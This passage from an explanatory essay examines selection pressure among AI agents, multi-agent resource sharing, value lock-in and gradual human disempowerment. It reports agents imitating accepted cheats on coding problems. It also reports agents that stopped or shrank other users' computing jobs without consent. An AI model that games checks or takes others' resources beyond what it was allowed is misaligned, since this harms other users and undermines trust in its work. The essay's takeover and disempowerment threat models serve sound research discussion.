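The cheating habit mostly did not last. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent for notes from agents that had seen no cheat. In the networks, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem obeyed the rule. The cheat spread through imitation. The models themselves never changed, and cheating agents did not leave more copies than honest ones, so these experiments provide little evidence about which agents would survive a long competition.

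### One agent for each person

Some people hope for a balance of power in which each person has an agent to defend their interests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served all the users. The 77 scenarios involved four kinds of shared resource: a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a software release, a clinic's calendar, and a group order or booking. No scenario had enough of the resource to give every user everything they wanted.

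The table shows results for two Anthropic models when team members could message one another. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. For the clinic, success meant both seeing an urgent patient in time and finding a new appointment for the patient who gave up theirs.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
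|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

With group orders and bookings, the single agent honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

Greed explains little of this. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. In group orders, an agent could check out before reading a message with another user's request. The single agent also had the advantage of seeing every request, while each team member began with only its own user's.

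Some agents took resources from others. When agents shared a computing budget, those from OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did this about 0.6 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, although the users whose jobs were stopped may not have benefited. This was small-scale displacement by agents working for people with ordinary, complex wants.

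Paliskara and colleagues removed much of the gap without changing the models. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking and following up raised the Opus 5 team from 71 to 95 percent and the Sonnet 5 team from 65 to 92 percent, better than the single agent in both cases. If the agents had wanted incompatible things strongly enough to compete for them, a few instructions would probably have helped much less.

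### What selection among AI agents would need

The experiments on competition and teamwork meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection only partly and briefly.

| Study | What varied | How the winner spread | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Two messages about the same item | Training taught the model to imitate it | One pass of training |
| Vaid, in networks | Honest and cheating code | Neighbors saw it and imitated it | Five rounds |
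| Paliskara and colleagues | How agents treated one another | It did not spread | A single run |

Runs this short were unlikely to show the slow changes that the simplification version predicts. The agents also could not keep what they won, because the computing budget belonged to the users, and they could not spend it on copies of themselves. No agent was much more powerful than the people running the experiment, who could stop it at any time. The results therefore do not show how agents far more powerful than people would behave if they held their own resources for decades.

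Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, thinks the dangerous agents would be those able to reproduce on their own. Living things die without food and energy, and natural selection has given them a drive to survive, grow and compete. A language model has no such drive. Its makers and users select it for being useful, which he expects to make it submissive, even to the point of flattering people who need to hear the truth. It has also absorbed human values from human writing. He argues that a model asked for a paperclip factory will not suggest human bodies as raw material, because almost nothing it has read makes that a plausible next step.

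Heylighen uses this to reject the orthogonality thesis, at least for language models. He argues that an agent that judged every step only by its effect on one goal would have to consider more plans than it could compare. In chess, about 30 possible moves per turn over 60 turns give some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. He concludes that real intelligence needs many built-in values to pick out what is relevant, and so cannot serve a single simple goal.

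Chess fits his argument poorly. Programs whose only goal is to win have beaten the best human players for decades while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They need good rules for deciding which moves deserve attention, but those rules don't have to include concern for the opponent. His argument rules out a perfect optimizer, but the worry is about very good ones, which it doesn't rule out. It is more convincing as an explanation of why today's language models tend to pick up people's values as they learn from people what is relevant.

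Selection for usefulness is not entirely reassuring either. El and Zou's models became more useful to people who wanted sales or votes, but their messages to the audience usually became less honest. The agents that stopped other users' jobs were also trying to be useful, and neither they nor El and Zou's models had any drive to reproduce.

Heylighen warns that agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently could evolve values that conflict with human ones. If they needed electricity to make more copies, they might compete with people for it, as the machine on the island does. He therefore advises against letting AI agents replicate, especially if the copies can vary. Hendrycks, by contrast, expects ordinary commercial competition to produce selfish AI systems even while people do the copying. Both kinds of selection could also act on the same agent. If an agent paid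 for its own computing out of its earnings, customers would still choose it for its usefulness, but its profits would determine how many copies it could run.

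## Ways to protect weaker agents with complex values, and their costs

The town on the island could try to save its concert hall by signing an agreement with the machine, stopping anyone from building machines that aim only to grow, or making its half of the power plant too hard to capture. It could also lock in its own values so that years of competition can't erode them. Each protection would undermine a different step in the argument, but each has a weakness.

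| Protection | What it would remove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | The strong agent's reason to take resources | They fail with an agent that wants the fight |
| Limits on power-maximizers | Rivals that gain an edge by wanting only growth | They need strong central control |
| Defenses | The strong agent's ability to take resources | They may not save a very small holder |
| Lock-in | The slow change of values under competition | It can make bad values permanent |
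| Keeping institutions dependent on people | The slow loss of people's power | A country that does this alone may fall behind |

### What agreements can fix

Two rivals who both lose by racing have a reason to stop, but each has to trust the other to stop too. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how two countries could train an AI whose goal is to enforce a treaty between them, then design all their military and police machines to obey that treaty. Each country would need to check the other's machines, which would require much better ways of reading an AI's goals from its inner workings.

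Agents can also agree to divide resources in a way that makes scarcity matter less. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes the same resources can serve different goals. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could build a society that has both.

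Such bargains are much harder when both sides always want more and each wants to use all matter in its own exact way. Similar values don't necessarily help, because two groups that worship different gods may both want every temple, while an environmentalist could easily bargain with either. If value is fragile, an agent with almost the town's values might be a worse trading partner than one that wants completely different things.

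Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless those who do care hand over resources. Suppose agents use 4 percent of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit of harm counts 20 times as much as a unit of good. The other 96 percent produces 96 units of good, but the harm cancels 80 of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that agents with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

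None of this works on a power-maximizer that values the waste an agreement would prevent. Setting a good example doesn't work either. Carlsmith points out that nobody gains by cooperating with a leopard, though a country that holds back from an arms race may persuade a reluctant rival to do the same.

### Limiting power-maximizers

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require preventing power-maximizers from arising, or at least from growing strong enough to matter. This might mean banning people from creating them, and also limiting space settlement, reproduction, technological development or weapons building. He compared such measures to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

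The controllers would have to watch their own society as well as outsiders. People and organizations that pursue power as a means can come to want it for itself, and those that do may compete slightly better. This competitive pressure would act on companies, governments and individuals, and might produce many partial power-maximizers before a pure one. Carlsmith is unsure whether anyone could suppress this pressure everywhere while still letting people learn and change their minds.

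Even if control is possible, its supporters may not get the version they wanted. The bad versions Carlsmith lists include totalitarian rule, stagnation, incompetence, a uniform culture, and the vices of guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out. Power-maximizers would also have a strong incentive to capture any government powerful enough to stop them all.

A member of Carlsmith's audience raised the further problem that a civilization that had limited its own competitiveness might later meet aliens that had not. Carlsmith agreed that the civilization would then lose or have to spend heavily on an arms race, but he guesses that life is too rare for such a meeting to happen.

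Narrower limits would be less dangerous. Another questioner suggested allowing every set of values except growth for its own sake. Carlsmith thought this would help if only a few sets of values had an unfair advantage, but he first wanted to check which others might have one, such as those of agents that lie and steal freely or don't care what their successors value. When someone remarked that his conclusion resembled what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, he agreed that it wasn't far off.

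### A world run by power-maximizers

How much control is worth risking depends partly on how bad the alternative would be. On the usual bleak view, competition eliminates consciousness because unconscious workers produce more. Another possibility is a world full of suffering.

Carlsmith thinks such a world might still contain conscious minds and a lot of variety. He is less confident about pleasure, which would survive if it comes with getting what one wants.

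The variety could last because no strategy beats all others. Carlsmith's example is a shark, which beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

The reasoning behind the theorems on proxies also counts against these hopes. Power and goodness may go together now, but if selection favors only power, power will tend to increase without goodness wherever that is possible. One questioner suggested that the new world might contain good things that people haven't thought of. Carlsmith replied that specific things don't usually appear by accident. Another questioner thought that even intelligence might disappear, because a mindless plague could consume a galaxy with fewer resources. That seems possible where nobody fights back, but a plague that couldn't solve new problems would eventually meet an opponent able to solve them.

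Carlsmith suggested that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature, which some admire and others find horrifying.

### Attack and defense across space

If defending something took far fewer resources than capturing it, the town could keep its share without a treaty or a world government. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge imagined a war between equally advanced civilizations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Millidge concluded that the attacker would have to use far more resources than the defender and would probably lose more than it could gain.

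The attacker has three main weapons, and distance weakens each one:

- **Lasers** arrive without warning, because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker sees a target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a floating habitat had changed its speed by one meter per second just after the light left, it would now be about a thousand times as far from its expected position as Earth is from the Sun.
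- **Projectiles** can steer toward a moving target, but they travel slower than light, so the defender can see them coming. Space is so empty that pushing one slightly off course is enough.
- **Invasion fleets** have to slow down when they arrive, which makes them easy to see, and they fight millions of light-years from their supplies.

The advantage shrinks over shorter distances. The table shows how long a defender has between seeing a projectile's launch and being hit.

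| Projectile's speed | From a star 10 light-years away | From Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of light speed | 13 months | 278,000 years |
| 99% | 37 days | 25,000 years |
| 99.9% | 4 days | 2,500 years |

On and near Earth, attackers may have the advantage. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict between states in space favors whichever side seizes the initiative. On the ground, drones are currently much cheaper to build than to stop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calculates that a large aircraft hangar could hold one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth. People living on one planet with a predictable orbit are also easy targets for anyone with a powerful enough laser.

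Millidge's conclusion is about equally powerful agents, so it doesn't directly apply to one with far fewer resources than its attacker. Suppose a town owns one star and spends a tenth of its resources on defenses, and an attacker has to spend ten times as much as the town did. Conquest then uses up a whole star's worth of resources and yields at most 0.9. An attacker that wanted resources would end up with less than it started with, whether it owned two stars or a billion.

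A power-maximizer that didn't mind wasting resources would need only enough of them to win. If it owned a thousand stars and was willing to use them all, a town with one star would need a defensive advantage of a thousand to one, even if it put the whole star into defense. Strong defenses therefore protect small holders best against agents that care about losses, which are also the agents most likely to keep an agreement.

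Fear of revenge might deter some attackers. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilizations, assumes that neither attack nor defense is certain to work. Settlements far from their star and colony ships that had already left might survive a first strike. But civilizations many light-years apart can't easily verify each other's promises, so a peaceful one would have trouble proving it was harmless.

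Defense may also require living less efficiently. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that the best structures for collecting energy may be too large and fragile to dodge attacks. A town that scattered its people among small moving habitats would be safer but would collect less energy from its star.

Some disasters would get past any defense. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Jordan Stone, 2025) discusses vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would destroy everything it reached. If a million settled star systems each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting one, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one in the first century and over a 99.99 percent chance within ten centuries. Stone argues that such a disaster is almost inevitable without extremely effective government across all settlements. Nobody knows whether vacuum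 decay can be triggered, but if it can, good defenses would not remove the case for central control.

### Making values last

Competition can also cause value erosion, in which people gradually give up what they care about to keep up with their rivals. Lock-in would stop this by making the values that guide a society permanent. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill relies on earlier work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, who describe how a dominant power could use AI to preserve a constitution:

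1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it.
2. Make every military and police machine obey the constitution and consult the AI in disputes.
3. Store copies of the AI in many places.
4. As the working versions learn and change, restart an original copy to check that they still have the same goal.

The last step would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person what they had meant by the US Constitution.

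Digital minds make this easier because software can correct copying errors. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage at a given place in its code between checks. With five copies, a majority vote fails only if at least three have damage in the same place, which has a chance of about one in 100 million. With 11 copies, the chance of failure is less than one in a million billion. The vote protects against damage that occurs independently in each copy, but it would preserve any mistake in the original.

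People might also keep their values in power by living indefinitely, designing their successors' preferences, or altering their own minds so that no argument could change their values. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling his government, police and army with digital copies of himself.

A government wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which leaders who are secure for ten years use the time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. Suppose they have a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period. If that chance halves in each later period, they have about an 81 percent chance of ruling forever. If it stays at 10 percent, they have a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but will eventually fall.

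However, keeping its values doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its resources. In the earlier 500-year example, the town loved concerts throughout and still ended up with 0.8 percent of the total wealth. Lock-in would also need something to protect the town's share, such as good defenses. Those would preserve whatever division of resources existed when they appeared, fair or not. If stars went to whoever arrived first, a brief early lead could become permanent.

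### The danger of locking in bad values

The same methods would work for a dictator. MacAskill thinks a permanent dictator who could design new citizens might create ones who sincerely supported him, so he would not need to spy on them.

Well-meaning people could also do lasting damage. If moral views improve partly because new generations replace old ones, parents who could choose their children's values might stop that improvement. Everyone also has a reason to lock in their own values before others do. A democrat might want to lock in democracy to keep fascists from taking over, and a fascist would have the same reason to lock in fascism.

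The fragility thesis strengthens this objection. If values that are almost right still lose most of what matters, a constitution that leaves out one important value could make that loss permanent. Anyone who accepts the thesis therefore has good reason to fear both the erosion of present values and a hurried attempt to preserve them.

Waiting for everyone to agree may not solve the problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people reflecting on morality to walkers who leave the same spot in different directions, close together at first but far apart later. They suspect that much of today's agreement is about things like health and wealth, which help with many goals, and that it will weaken once people have plenty of both.

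They place more hope in compromise among many views, which requires power to stay widely spread. Suppose one person in a hundred has the right values. A ruling group of ten people chosen at random has about a 10 percent chance of including one of them, but a group of a thousand is almost certain to. A small share of the universe could also give holders of some views nearly everything they want.

Having more independent groups also means having more groups that could make threats, so this approach still needs some shared rules. MacAskill calls the goal "viatopia", which *Better Futures* (2025) defines as a state in which society can steer itself toward the best outcomes without having decided in advance what they are. Such a society would have to protect the process by which it changes its views while leaving the results open.

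### Losing power without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI tried to take it. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to spread ideas. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people.

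Suppose the island's economy produces 1,000 units a year and 60 percent goes to the town's workers. Automation then raises output tenfold but cuts the workers' share to 3 percent, so their income falls from 600 units to 300. The workers could vote for a larger share, but the plant's owners can now spend far more on influencing the vote. Kulveit and colleagues stress that losses in one area can spread to others in this way.

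Even dictators have so far depended on soldiers and officials, who could desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that loyal machines would remove this check.

Carlsmith distinguishes people's labor from their values. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't do the guarding, but their values still direct the work. AI systems could likewise do all the work on people's behalf. He thinks human labor is very unlikely to stay competitive, so long-term protection would have to ensure that human values direct the AIs' work. Those values might still be at a disadvantage against simpler ones, even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

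Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies:

- measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and government
- limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing the income that AI produces
- strengthen people's influence through faster and more representative democracy and AI systems that act for individuals
- study how to keep a whole society, and not just each AI system, working for people

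Measuring influence seems the easiest of these to start, since it doesn't require any country to give up an advantage. AI representatives would need good rules for working together, as Paliskara and colleagues showed in their experiments.

Taxes and mandatory oversight could slow growth, so a country that adopted them when its rival did not might fall behind, as the town fell behind the machine that reinvested everything. The two countries could avoid this by adopting the same rules, provided the rival's government still cared about what the rules protect.
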